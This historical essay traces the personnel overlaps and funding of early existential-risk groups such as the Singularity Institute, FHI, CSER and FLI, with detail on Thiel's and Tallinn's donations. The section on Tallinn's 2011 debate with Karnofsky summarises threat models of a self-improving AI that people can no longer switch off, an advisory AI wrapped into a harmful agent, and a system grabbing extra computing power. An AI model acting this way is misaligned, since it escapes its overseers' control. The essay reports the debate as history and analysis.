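Bostrom is the only one of those 26 people who also appears in the table for 2008 and 2009. The others included the economist Partha Dasgupta, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the conservation biologist William Sutherland and Stephen Hawking. Several had studied risk for years without any link to transhumanism. Jaan Tallinn, one of CSER's founders, had given money to the Singularity Institute, but donations are not among the listed roles. On this evidence, CSER recruited mostly from its own university and had few formal connections to the older organizations.

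Meanwhile, two of the strongest connections in the table, between IEET and Humanity+ and between the Singularity Institute and Lifeboat, had clearly weakened by the end of January 2013. Three of the four people in the Singularity Institute's column had left by then. Goertzel's research there ended in 2010, Vassar left in 2012 and Anissimov left in January 2013. Bostrom and Hughes had been off Humanity+'s board for three years. Repeating the table for 2013 would require IEET's and Lifeboat's full lists for that year.

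Several people had roles at both CSER and FLI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was not on the December 2012 list, but he had joined CSER's advisory board by 6 May 2014, when the University of Cambridge (2014) described him, Hawking and Tegmark as members. FLI started that year, with Tegmark and Tallinn among its founders. LittleSis's undated page on FLI lists eight people under leadership, and six of them had a role at CSER by May 2014: Tegmark, Tallinn, Hawking, Russell, Bostrom and the geneticist George Church. The other two are Elon Musk and the actor Morgan Freeman.

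Six out of eight is an overlap of 0.75, close to the figure for IEET and Humanity+. The exact number is not very reliable because it comes from a user-compiled list. But the two institutes shared a co-founder and several advisers, so they were clearly in close contact. Bostrom was their only link to the organizations of 2008.

An adviser's presence on two organizations' lists doesn't show that anything passed between them. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced the philosopher Peter Singer and Russell as advisers together. Singer was also one of Lifeboat's ethics advisers, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Christian Munthe joins the scientific advisory board of The Lifeboat Foundation*. A count of shared advisers would therefore link Lifeboat to the Cambridge centre through Singer, though nothing suggests that he brought anything from one to the other.

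### What an honorary adviser provides

An honorary adviser agrees to be listed but promises little or no work. The arrangement makes sense if the organization needs credibility more than advice. Huw Price, the philosopher who co-founded CSER, said in an interview with Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, that he and his colleagues chose advisers who were "extremely well-respected to counter any perception of flakiness" about the risks they studied.

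CSER especially needed its advisers' names because, for nearly three years, they were most of what an outsider could see of it. It launched its website in June 2012, and in April 2015 Hebden still described it as a network of people without a physical home. Its first three postdoctoral researchers were due to be in place that summer.

The press could easily mistake an adviser for the organization. The web address of a report in The Independent preserves the headline phrase "Stephen Hawking's team", though the report itself describes Martin Rees as leading the initiative and Hawking as one participant. Hawking had no more formal power at CSER than its other advisers, but he was the one most readers had heard of.

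Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, told Hebden that people wrongly assume a university will fund a centre once it has famous people attached. He had to raise the money from grants and private donors. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), posted on the rationalist forum LessWrong during the first press coverage that November, included the judgement that CSER had good people so far but that its output would depend hugely on whom it picked to run it.

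Advisers can benefit too. Gothenburg's philosophy department published Christian Munthe's invitation from Lifeboat as news, and mentioned Singer as a fellow adviser. Each new member could point to the existing members, which helps to explain how the list grew so quickly.

Advisory titles last a long time because nobody has much reason to remove them. Peterson was an adviser to the Singularity Institute by April 2011, and a December 2024 copy of MIRI's *Our Team* page still listed her as one of four "Spotlighted Advisors". By then the organization had changed its name, its head and much of its research. The page also lists Russell but gives no starting date, so it doesn't show whether he advised MIRI before 2014.

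### Lessons from company boards

Sociologists have studied similar ties between companies for decades. They call it an interlock when someone from one company sits on the board of another. *What Do Interlocks Do* (Mizruchi, 1996) reviewed the research on why these ties form and what they lead to, at a time when the study of interlocks was drawing increasing criticism.

Interlocks can form for different reasons. A company may invite a banker onto its board to get easier credit, or a lender may demand a seat to monitor a borrower. A young firm may want a respected name to reassure investors, or directors may just recommend people they know. Only the lender is seeking control, but a table of interlocks doesn't show this difference.

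The best-known effect of interlocks is the spread of practices between companies. In 1991 the sociologist Gerald Davis found that American companies were more likely to adopt the "poison pill", a defence against hostile takeovers, if they shared directors with companies that already had one. Other researchers linked interlocks to political unity among big companies. These findings concern imitation and shared outlook. A director who has seen a scheme work at one company can describe it to another company's board, but that board can still reject it.

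Even that effect seems to have depended on the period. Chu and Davis (2016) found that shared directors could no longer explain how practices spread among American companies. Companies had stopped recruiting directors in the way that had produced the old network's "inner circle" of people who sat on many boards.

The field has had more trouble showing that interlocks matter for anything larger. According to *Networks of corporate power revisited* (2011), researchers found clear patterns of shared directors, which differed between countries, but had limited success in answering what Mizruchi called the "So what?" question. Interest in the question has continued, and *"What do interlocks do" revisited* (2020) surveyed 718 publications that cited Mizruchi's review.

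A shared director does not prove that one company controls the other, because a director has only one vote on each board and influence could run either way or not at all. The two companies may also behave alike because they are in the same city or business, and would have done so without the shared director.

All of this applies even more to the existential-risk organizations, since most of the people they shared were not directors. An adviser without a vote has less control than the company directors in these studies, whose own influence is hard to demonstrate. The common-cause problem is also worse, because most of these people had read the same mailing lists in the 1990s and might have agreed about AI or nanotechnology even if no organization had listed them.

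Based on the research, one would expect imitation and cooperation, and there was some. In July 2008 Hughes and Treder spoke at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. By the end of that month IEET was planning a follow-up in California with the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Treder had co-founded. Lifeboat joined as a third host, according to IEET's December newsletter, *EMERGENCE* (2008), and the meeting took place on 14 November. Prisco had a role at all three hosts. These connections probably helped, though three small groups with the same interest could also have found each other without them.

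### Looking for a decision

A stronger claim would require evidence that a shared adviser changed a decision. No such case is on record for anyone in the table. Some decisions can be traced to particular people, but those people had a vote, worked for the organization or had money to give.

The clearest case is Goertzel's. In July 2008 the Singularity Institute and his own company, Novamente, backed the launch of OpenCog, a project to build a general AI. Goertzel directed OpenCog while he was also the institute's director of research and Novamente's acting chief executive. Google paid for eleven interns that summer. His advisory title at Lifeboat played no part in the arrangement. It isn't clear who at the institute approved the support. His work there ended two years later.

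Because the field had so few people, an extra role at one organization took time away from another. Hughes gave up running the World Transhumanist Association in 2006, mainly to put more effort into IEET. He stayed on as board secretary, which kept the two organizations formally connected, but the association lost most of his time.

IEET's people at Humanity+ had the best opportunity to control another organization, because they probably made up a majority of its elected board. There is no sign that they used this position to bring the two organizations together. Four of them left, and a reader commenting on IEET's notice called the departures a formal "divorce". The same reader hoped they would end claims, then on IEET's Wikipedia page, that IEET existed to make the leaders of Humanity+ look respectable. If others shared that suspicion, the overlap had become embarrassing for IEET, which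 wanted mainstream policymakers to listen to it.

According to Hebden, Tallinn's first concern was AI, but Rees's influence soon led CSER to take on synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering as well. Rees could do this because he was one of the centre's three founders. None of the advisers, including Bostrom, is credited with a comparable change.

Thiel is the adviser who most plausibly had real influence over an organization, and he owed little of it to his title, because the Singularity Institute relied heavily on his donations. When he became an adviser on 13 February 2006, his offer to match up to $100,000 in donations to the institute had already been running for nearly two months. Five years later, staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that he had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 they had raised over the past year, or between a third and a half.

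## The first donors: Brian and Sabine Atkins, Peter Thiel and James Martin

Until late 2002 the Singularity Institute relied on Brian and Sabine Atkins, the couple who had founded it with Yudkowsky. Thiel's first gift came more than five years after the founding. FHI's early money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave it to Oxford University rather than to Bostrom. The institutes' accounts suggest that they had separate funders, at least before Jaan Tallinn's gifts became important, so a shared donor probably does not explain why they came to study the same problems.

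### The Atkinses and Yudkowsky's fellowship

The Singularity Institute began accepting donations on 8 April 2001, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its founders presumably covered its costs for the more than eight months it had existed before then. In their best-documented contribution, the Atkinses funded a research fellowship that paid Yudkowsky $24,000 a year, and they let him live rent-free on property they owned. He estimated that replacing both would take about $32,000 a year, which puts the housing at about $8,000.

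In November 2002 Brian Atkins told supporters that he and Sabine could no longer give because of a long series of personal financial problems. He stressed that they still believed in the institute, and both stayed on its board. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* that an earlier donor had given enough to support him for four more months. After that he would live on his savings until they ran dangerously low, then look for a job that left him some energy for AI. He would consider that a failure, because he didn't think anyone could do the work part-time.

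Atkins wrote that the institute's main fund was unaffected and still growing. But Yudkowsky was a director as well as a paid fellow, and under a voluntary rule the institute could pay him only from gifts that donors had set aside for the fellowship. The rule protected other donors from a director who might vote himself a salary. It also meant that one couple's money troubles could leave him without pay even though the institute had money.

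The Atkinses caused this crisis without losing interest or quarreling with anyone. They kept their votes on the board after they stopped giving, whereas Thiel later gave far more money and had only an adviser's title.

Yudkowsky responded by asking for leads on small foundations where one or two founders could decide quickly, rather than trying to build up a large number of small donors. He thought a wealthy individual was even more likely to fund the work. He considered big foundations poor prospects because their interests were too narrow, their funding cycles were slow, and their committee members were "afraid of looking foolish to each other". Donors who can decide quickly can also stop quickly, so his approach would have led to much the same kind of dependence as before.

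The institute was still short of money eighteen months later. Emerson (2004) listed its donors for March and April in its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*. Edwin Evans gave $7,000, Mikko Rauhala gave $1,200, and two other people gave $200 each. Five monthly donors gave a combined $280 a month. If they paid in both months, the total was about $9,200, and Evans gave three-quarters of it. He is almost certainly the Edwin Evans who chaired the board a decade later.

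The institute was also seeking $10,000 in matching funds from major donors, and had $2,000 pledged. All the money raised would go towards what the bulletin called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky.

### Thiel's share of the budget

Thiel's first matching offer, in December 2005, was for up to $100,000, ten times the size of the 2004 drive. Donations then rose sharply. *SIAI* (2011), an analysis of the institute's tax returns, is the best account of the years before 2010. Its author had no ties to the institute but decided to become a donor while writing it.

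According to the analysis, Thiel gave $125,000 in 2007, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Thiel gave 39 per cent of the three donors' total, and a smaller share of all donations. His share may have been higher, because he had put up half of a $400,000 matching fund that May. If he paid the whole $200,000 within the year, he gave about half of the three donors' total.

Full figures are available from 2010. The table uses ProPublica's digest of the returns, except for the 2009 figure, which the institute's chief operating officer gave to GiveWell.

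| Year | Revenue | Donations | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $631,794 (gross receipts) | – | – | – |
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $644,669 | $439,831 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $955,744 | $430,443 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 |

In early 2011, staff gave GiveWell a rough estimate that Thiel had provided between a third and a half of the past year's income. These returns show a lower share. If "the past year" was roughly 2010, his $250,000 made up 33 per cent of donations and 27 per cent of all revenue. The institute was already earning about a sixth of its revenue from its programmes, mainly the Singularity Summit.

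The institute had a surplus of about $270,000 in 2010. Without Thiel's gift, it would still have covered the year's spending, with about $20,000 left over, but its savings at the end of the year would have lasted three and a half months at that rate of spending rather than eight. *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of the tax analysis, warned that losing any major donor would force the institute to cut its services.

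The institute also used its donors as evidence of its credibility. GiveWell's interviewer, Holden Karnofsky, objected that many impressive people had loose connections to the institute but few explicitly endorsed its mission. Staff answered that the two most impressive endorsers were probably Thiel and Tallinn, both donors. If Thiel had turned against the institute, it would have lost an endorser as well as a large part of its income.

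Some donors also had formal power. After the institute reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, its board changed considerably. An informed but unidentified commenter on the tax analysis wrote that the new board consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors. If so, donors held three of the five votes and could have dismissed the president.

The comment does not name the three. It also conflicts with the April 2011 list that has Kurzweil as a director, unless he had left or the list was out of date. Thiel was probably not one of the three, since the list has him only as an adviser.

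By the end of 2011 the institute wanted to rely less on a few donors. A forum post, *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011), reproduced an appeal that included a plan to diversify its funding by applying for grants for particular projects and promoting a credit card that benefited the charity. Neither was likely to replace a donor of Thiel's size soon, but donations passed $1 million in 2012. By the end of 2013 the charity had enough net assets to cover two and a half years of spending at that year's rate.

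### Thiel's other causes

Thiel gave larger sums to other people in the same circle. In September 2006 he pledged $3.5 million for anti-ageing research through the foundation behind the Methuselah Mouse Prize, an award for extending the lives of mice. He said he was backing Aubrey de Grey because he believed de Grey's approach would speed up progress towards longer, healthier lives. De Grey was later a fellow of IEET and an adviser to Lifeboat.

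In 2008 Thiel pledged $500,000 to the new Seasteading Institute, which aimed to set up self-governing communities at sea. By 2011 he had reportedly given it $1.25 million. AI was one of several ambitious causes he supported, and he pledged much more to research on ageing. In November 2010 he presented eight non-profits, including the Singularity Institute, to other potential donors. The Singularity Institute took part in a similar event in December 2011, so he was still promoting it then.

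When Thiel stopped giving is harder to establish. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists the Thiel Foundation as a past contributor, with a total of $1,627,000. Donors count as recent if they gave at least $500 in the previous five years, so the foundation's substantial support had ended by spring 2021 at the latest. The list doesn't date individual gifts or explain why donors stopped, and linking Thiel's withdrawal to a particular disagreement would be a guess.

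The totals on that list are a poor guide to who mattered before 2013:

- For recent donors they include matching funds that a gift attracted, which makes Thiel's total hard to compare with Tallinn's very similar one.
- They cover the charity's whole history. Open Philanthropy, a later funder, has given nearly ten times as much as Thiel, but none of it in this period.
- Donors appear only if they wish to. The Atkinses are missing, and so is Zahra, although his 2007 gift alone was far above the $5,000 threshold.

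MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names or describes twelve donors of at least $500,000 each. Five of them became known or made their money in cryptocurrency, and three of those five are anonymous. The page gives little indication that a few hundred thousand dollars from Thiel once made up a third of the early institute's donations.

### Martin's gift and FHI's income

James Martin had made his fortune in computing and written more than a hundred books, many about technology. He had also produced a documentary that featured Bostrom. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, which Ough describes as the largest gift the university had ever received. The money set up a school of research institutes, later called the Oxford Martin School, which included FHI. The School's first funding for FHI was £1.3 million, less than 2 per cent of Martin's gift.

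Sandberg recalls that Martin took a special interest in FHI's research and spoke up for it when he visited Oxford. But Martin had already given the money away, and it reached FHI through the School. The School's director, Ian Goldin, expected institutes to show how their research could change policy, and the School helped pay for that outreach.

Sandberg's report on FHI has a note on the institute's income from 2005 to 2016. These are the amounts, with their shares of the total:

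| Source | Years | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | 31% |
| Oxford Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | 29% |
| Amlin, an insurer | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | 22% |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £0.76m | 18% |
| **Total** | | **£4.16m** | **100%** |

Sandberg gives the split as 60 per cent from the School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors, which matches his figures once rounded. He also mentions £225,000 from a private donor to supplement the future technology programme, but it is unclear whether the £760,000 includes this. If it doesn't, the shares become 57, 21 and 22 per cent, which still round to the same split.

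The split omits the European Union's grant for the enhancement project of 2006 to 2008 and the $1.8 million that FHI researchers won in FLI's first round of grants in 2015, the latter possibly because most of the money arrived later. The School's share of FHI's income was therefore probably below 60 per cent, but we can't tell how far below without knowing the size of the European grant.

Bostrom recorded only £417,000 in direct grants from the School for 2009 to 2012, well below the average rate. If those grants were all it paid directly in those years, about £880,000 of the £1.3 million came between 2006 and 2008, and the School's support then fell from nearly £300,000 a year to about £100,000.

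Sandberg quotes a forum comment from FHI about the less relevant work it took on when private money was short. The commenter worried that private donors would decline to give because of that work.

### Which institute depended more on one funder

The Singularity Institute has a reputation for living on one rich man's money, but FHI relied more heavily on its largest funder.

| Institute | Period | Largest funder | Amount | Income it is compared with | Share |
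|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | March–April 2004 | Edwin Evans | $7,000 | About $9,200 in donations | 76% |
| Singularity Institute | 2007 | Thiel | $125,000 | At least $323,000 in donations | 39% at most |
| Singularity Institute | 2010 | Thiel | $250,000 | $756,002 in donations | About 33% |
| FHI | 2005–2016 | Oxford Martin School | £2.5m | £4.16m in listed income | 60% |

The periods differ in length, and the 2007 figure would be higher if Thiel paid his whole matching pledge that year. But FHI probably relied on the School even more before Amlin started paying in 2013. Even if every private gift in the table arrived before then, the School's first £1.3 million would have been 63 per cent of the combined total from the School and private donors.

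FHI was not clearly richer than the Singularity Institute. FHI's listed income averaged about £380,000 a year between 2006 and 2016, or a little under $600,000 at 2010 exchange rates. The Singularity Institute took in more than $900,000 in 2010.

The same share of funding carried different risks depending on the donor. Thiel could stop giving whenever he liked, and the Atkinses' support had ended with a single email. The School committed money for several years at a time, so FHI usually knew when a grant would run out. Martin died in 2013, but the School's second programme continued into 2014.

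FHI depended more on its university. Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million in 2018, but a large part remained unspent. Sandberg blames the philosophy faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and the hiring freezes that followed, problems a donor could not fix. The Singularity Institute had no host university and could hire anyone it could afford.

### Few funders in common

The smaller groups had little money to share. In November 2007, the Lifeboat Foundation announced its 100th donor, who gave $100. It reached its 500th adviser two months later, so it had found recruiting advisers much easier than raising money. The only documented gift to the World Transhumanist Association was the $10,000 that Bostrom found for it in 2004. It is unclear how IEET funded itself in these years.

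The Singularity Institute and Bostrom's circle already had people in common by then. The 2004 bulletin carried an endorsement from Sandberg, twenty months before he started at FHI. It also announced that the Singularity Institute was sponsoring the annual conference of the World Transhumanist Association, where Bostrom, the association's chair, was due to speak. This small financial tie was with a transhumanist organization, and FHI did not yet exist.

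There is no sign that Thiel or the Atkinses funded FHI before 2013, or that Martin's money reached the Singularity Institute. Sandberg does not name FHI's private donors, and some of them may have supported both institutes. Even if all of them did, their gifts, including the separate £225,000, would have made up less than a quarter of FHI's listed income up to 2016. Shared donors therefore can't explain much of what the two institutes had in common in these years.

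## Jaan Tallinn's donations and the founding of the Cambridge centre

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, eventually gave money to existential-risk groups in California, Oxford, Cambridge and Massachusetts. Nobody else in this history is known to have supported so many of them so early. He had studied physics, written computer games with two schoolmates, and built the file-sharing program Kazaa, whose technology went into the Internet telephone service Skype. He sold his Skype shares when eBay bought the company in 2005. Most accounts call him Skype's co-founder, though the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge describes him as a founding engineer.

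### From reader to donor

In 2009 Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's posts on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky's argument about recursive self-improvement persuaded him. An AI good enough at designing AIs could build a better one, which could build a better one still, until people could no longer switch it off. The mathematician I. J. Good had published the idea in 1965, but Tallinn first encountered it in Yudkowsky's version.

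Singularity Institute staff told GiveWell in February 2011 that Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the argument, had found none, and was now a donor. They had an obvious interest in telling this story, and they didn't say whom he had asked. Asking AI researchers who had never heard of Yudkowsky would be a much harder test of the argument than asking people who already went to the Singularity Summit.

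Tallinn's first gift therefore came by early 2011, but its size is unknown. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) instead traces his concern to his early investment in the London AI company DeepMind. His concern probably came before the investment, because DeepMind started in 2010, a year after he read Yudkowsky, and in May 2011 he said that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention.

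### The argument with Holden Karnofsky

GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, had told the institute's staff that a conversation with Tallinn might help change his mind about the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 and then argued by email until 24 June. They published the exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Dario Amodei was also on the call. A decade later he co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first funding round.

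Tallinn was modest in his claims for the institute. He said he knew little about its research and that its most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem. He wanted it to build tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AI whose behaviour strayed from expected norms. He thought the institute had enough money for its existing work, but that more would be useful if it could find a way to expand the search for answers.

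Karnofsky compared this to designing Facebook before the Internet existed. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster in double digits, so he thought like a patient with a terminal disease. Even if it was too early for the work to succeed, he thought doing nothing was much worse.

They also disagreed about how to judge the staff. Karnofsky saw few technical credentials and suggested that people with real insight into AI should be able to produce something commercially useful along the way, such as translation software. Tallinn had no interest in such by-products and vouched for the staff's intelligence himself, citing his experience of programming for most of his life.

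Most of the emails were about a single imagined machine, which Karnofsky compared to Google Maps. It would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, but it would only give advice:

1. The user states a goal.
2. The program goes through a fixed list of possible actions and predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data.
3. It scores the outcomes against the goal.
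4. It reports the best action, and a person decides whether to carry it out.

Karnofsky expected the first AGI to look like this because nearly all existing software did. If so, the main danger would be a greedy or malicious user, and research on giving a self-modifying machine the right goals would help little.

Tallinn replied that anyone could turn the adviser into an agent by attaching a short "master" program. He gave the example of a program that kept asking the adviser which data to send over the Internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sent it. He added that the owners would be tempted to let the machine improve its own code, especially if they had rivals, and that the prediction step itself might be unsafe, since a system faced with a very hard question might grab more computing power to answer it.

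Karnofsky thought a sensible owner would have no need to take such risks, because a machine able to rewrite itself usefully could probably already design weapons or cure diseases. He also saw no reason why a formula that turned data into predictions would interfere with anything outside the computer.

On the last day Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as a claim that several things were all true, with a combined probability of at least 99 per cent. The first AGI would be an adviser of this kind (A), it would have no harmful side effects (B), and nobody would use it to build a different kind of AGI (C). In symbols,

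P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

If each of the three conditions has a probability of 0.9, the product is only about 0.73. To reach 0.99, the probabilities would have to average about 0.997. Tallinn put the product below 10 per cent because of "too many ANDs" alone, and probably below 1 per cent after weighing other evidence. But three conditions give a product of 10 per cent only if each has slightly less than an even chance, so the number of conditions doesn't support Tallinn's figure unless one already doubts each of them.

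The restatement also left out much of Karnofsky's case, and he replied that it wasn't exactly his position. He thought the most likely outcome was that narrow AI, meaning systems very good at one kind of task, would make the institute's work irrelevant before anyone built an AGI. He also saw a strong possibility that the whole framework was wrong and the debate would look silly in fifty years. Amodei had raised a similar doubt on the phone, saying the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened. Karnofsky's argument was mostly a set of alternatives like these, only one of which had to be true.

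Karnofsky concluded that he and Tallinn disagreed more about philosophy and how people would behave than about computer science. In a comment quoted in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, he praised Tallinn's thoughtfulness but said he still disagreed with the institute's approach. He later recalled that for some time he had thought his main dispute with the institute's supporters was about whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit could justify a donation. That dispute did not apply to Tallinn, who thought the danger was large and that there was at least a 10 per cent chance of AGI within twenty years. Karnofsky called that estimate not unreasonable.

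The emails also show an idea passing from Bostrom to Karnofsky through Tallinn. On 17 May Tallinn wrote that he hoped to meet Bostrom the following week and would put Karnofsky's arguments to him. On 25 May he sent a classification from Bostrom's unfinished book, which divided AGIs into oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out wishes and sovereigns that act on an open-ended mandate. So within about a week the director of FHI had probably helped a donor defend the Singularity Institute to an outside evaluator, without the two needing a shared formal position. Tallinn was also a less independent judge of the institute than he might seem, because he took objections to someone who already shared its concerns.

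Tallinn continued to support the institute, which quoted him in its appeal to donors at the end of 2011, identifying him as Skype's co-founder. Karnofsky remained critical of the institute and published a long critique of it in 2012.

### A taxi in Copenhagen

That summer Tallinn made the same case to the philosopher Huw Price, with more success. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), Price recalled sharing a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price had run the Centre for Time at the University of Sydney since 2002 and was about to move to Cambridge, where his employment began in October 2011, according to the University of Cambridge's case study *Existential Risk*.

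Price had heard such arguments many times before. By Tallinn's 2018 account, Price began to take them seriously because someone with a reputation for practical work in software did. Tallinn said he was deliberately using the "brand" he had acquired as a side effect of his career to draw attention to arguments that he believed but that people would otherwise ignore. CSER's eminent advisers later lent their reputations to the centre in the same way.

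Price took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, where colleagues queued to shake his hand. It is less clear how Martin Rees joined them, but the most likely connection is Trinity, where Rees was Master until 2012 and Price was a fellow. Rees probably needed little persuading, because he had published his own book on the threats to civilization in 2003, well before Tallinn had read Yudkowsky.

By June 2012 the three men had a website and eight advisers. Tallinn provided the initial funding, close to $200,000 according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* The notice for a public lecture by the founders at the University of Cambridge lists Price as the contact, which suggests that he did much of the organizing. The university contributed its name, Price's salaried post and, by the end of the year, more than half the advisers.

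It did not provide a staff or a building. According to its case study, the executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who came from FHI, was employed from April 2015. The researcher Shahar Avin followed in September 2015 and Catherine Rhodes in January 2016. If Tallinn's first gift had to last from the launch of the website until April 2015, it came to about $70,000 a year, enough to pay one person to apply for grants but not to fund a research programme.

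The research money came from elsewhere, including the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which the Berggruen Institute's short biography *Huw Price* names as a funder of CSER's project on Managing Extreme Technological Risk. Hiring dates suggest that the project began in 2015. The foundation isn't known to have supported the Singularity Institute or FHI before then, so CSER's research probably depended less on the existing circle than its founding did. The journalist Richard Sergay interviewed Price, Rees, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes, but not Tallinn, for the foundation's series on its grants.

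Without Tallinn, Price might never have taken up the subject, and the centre would have needed other funding for its first years. But Rees soon widened the centre's topics beyond AI, so Tallinn's gift did not let him choose them.

### What he gave, and to whom

Tallinn's gifts are much better documented after 2013 than before. Since 2019 most have gone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes the grants it recommends and each grant's donor. The table covers grants to the early organizations and two successors. The later sums are recommended grants that list Tallinn as the donor, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

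| Organization | His role | Up to 2013 | After 2013 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (MIRI) | Donor | Donor by February 2011; amount unknown | $877,000 in 2020 and 2024; matching pledge of $1,607,000 in 2025 | GiveWell; Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| CSER | Co-founder | Close to $200,000 in 2012 | $202,000 in 2020 and 2021 | Popular Science; Survival and Flourishing Fund |
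| FHI | Donor | No dated gift | $761,000 in 2020 and 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| FLI | Co-founder | Not yet founded | $377,000 in 2020 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Donor | No dated gift | $415,000 from 2020 to 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Foresight Institute | Donor | No dated gift | $1,075,000 from 2022 to 2026; matching pledge of $293,000 in 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
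| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | Donor | Not yet founded | $230,000 in 2024 and 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

A matching pledge pays out only if the recipient raises money from others. These sums exclude grants from the fund's own account, which Tallinn had funded indirectly. Including those grants would add $253,000 for FLI in 2019 and 2020, and $90,000 for CSER in 2019.

MIRI credits Tallinn with $1,631,447 in total up to April 2026, including the matching funds that his gifts attracted. It doesn't say how much of this dates from before 2013. It also lists $3,372,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $1,101,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that he gave through before the fund existed. The three figures add up to about $6.1 million, but Tallinn's own total is lower because other donors have also given through the fund.

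Only $30,000 of the $761,000 for FHI went to Oxford University. BERI received the rest, for its own collaboration with FHI and for FHI's Centre for the Governance of AI. BERI was founded to help existential-risk institutes. By 2020 FHI badly needed an outside body to spend money on its behalf, because the philosophy faculty had frozen FHI's hiring.

The fund has recommended grants to five of the nine organizations in this history's opening table. It lists none for the other four: the former World Transhumanist Association, IEET, the Lifeboat Foundation and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. In 2026 the fund recommended that the Foresight Institute receive $769,000 from Tallinn, before any matching money, more than three times what Foresight spent in all of 2013.

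### One donor for several groups

Tallinn spread his money because he believed the world needed "a diversity of research teams and tactics", as he told Karnofsky in 2011. At the time, he knew of only two to five groups that took AI safety seriously, depending on how he counted. He later said that he gave seed money to people who seemed capable and shared his aims, and increased it if they stayed and became productive. By 2018 he had supported between 10 and 20 organizations and projects. Popular Science counted 11, each with a different approach to AI safety, "in the hope that one might stick".

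He was also less sure which danger to expect. At first he had one clear scenario, Yudkowsky's, and he said in 2018 that he missed those days. As more people entered the field with arguments he could find no flaw in, he gave each some weight. That uncertainty was a good reason to fund several groups.

Sharing a donor also has practical advantages. A donor who knows several institutes can compare their work and help people carry on when one closes. Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, and that year the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $170,000 from Tallinn for Bostrom's next organization, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

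The drawback is that the recipients can all lose their main donor at once. Suppose three institutes each have a main donor with a one-in-five chance of stopping in a given year. The probability that all three lose their donor in the same year is 1 in 125 if the donors are separate and decide independently, but 1 in 5 if one person funds all three. In both cases, an average of 0.6 institutes a year lose their main donor, but when a shared donor stops, none of the three is left to take in the others' staff.

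Kahn reported in 2020 that Tallinn kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency. That made this risk more than theoretical, because a crash would have hurt every group he supported at once. Instead, his grants rose steeply in 2021, to between $15 million and $20 million according to *Timeline of AI safety*.

The groups Tallinn funded also depended on his judgement. If Karnofsky was right and Tallinn had overrated the danger from self-improving AI, that error would have affected his choice of every group he funded on that basis. The groups might then seem to confirm one another independently, when each partly reflected what a single donor found convincing. His habit of giving some weight to every argument he couldn't refute reduces this problem, but he was still the one checking the arguments for errors.

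Sharing a donor may also discourage criticism. A researcher whose salary comes from Tallinn has a reason not to criticize him or the other institutes he founded or supports. Nobody is on record as having held back for this reason, but people who did would be unlikely to say so. Tallinn's published exchange with Karnofsky is some evidence that he could take disagreement well. But Karnofsky didn't need his money, so the exchange is weak evidence of how freely a grantee could speak.

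### Handing over the choice

By 2018 Tallinn wanted to give more, partly because he thought the human economy might not survive the arrival of human-level AI, which would make any money he had kept worthless. He asked BERI to help turn his personal giving into something more like an institution.

Andrew Critch, who had co-founded BERI, set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund with Tallinn's support. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, which had received the money from Tallinn. The fund organizes applications and advises donors on where to give. Critch helped develop the S-process, the fund's method of choosing grants.

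In that process, a changing group of assessors reads the applications. Each assessor estimates how much good an applicant would do with each additional sum of money. A computer simulation then assigns money to the applicants that each assessor values most, until the budget runs out. The donors decide how much weight to give each assessor.

The S-process can fund a divisive applicant that an ordinary committee might reject. Suppose three assessors control $1 million each, and only one of them believes in a certain project. A majority vote would give the project nothing, but under the S-process it could get up to $1 million from the assessor who believes in it. The final grants therefore reflect disagreements among the assessors, which partly answers the worry about correlated judgement.

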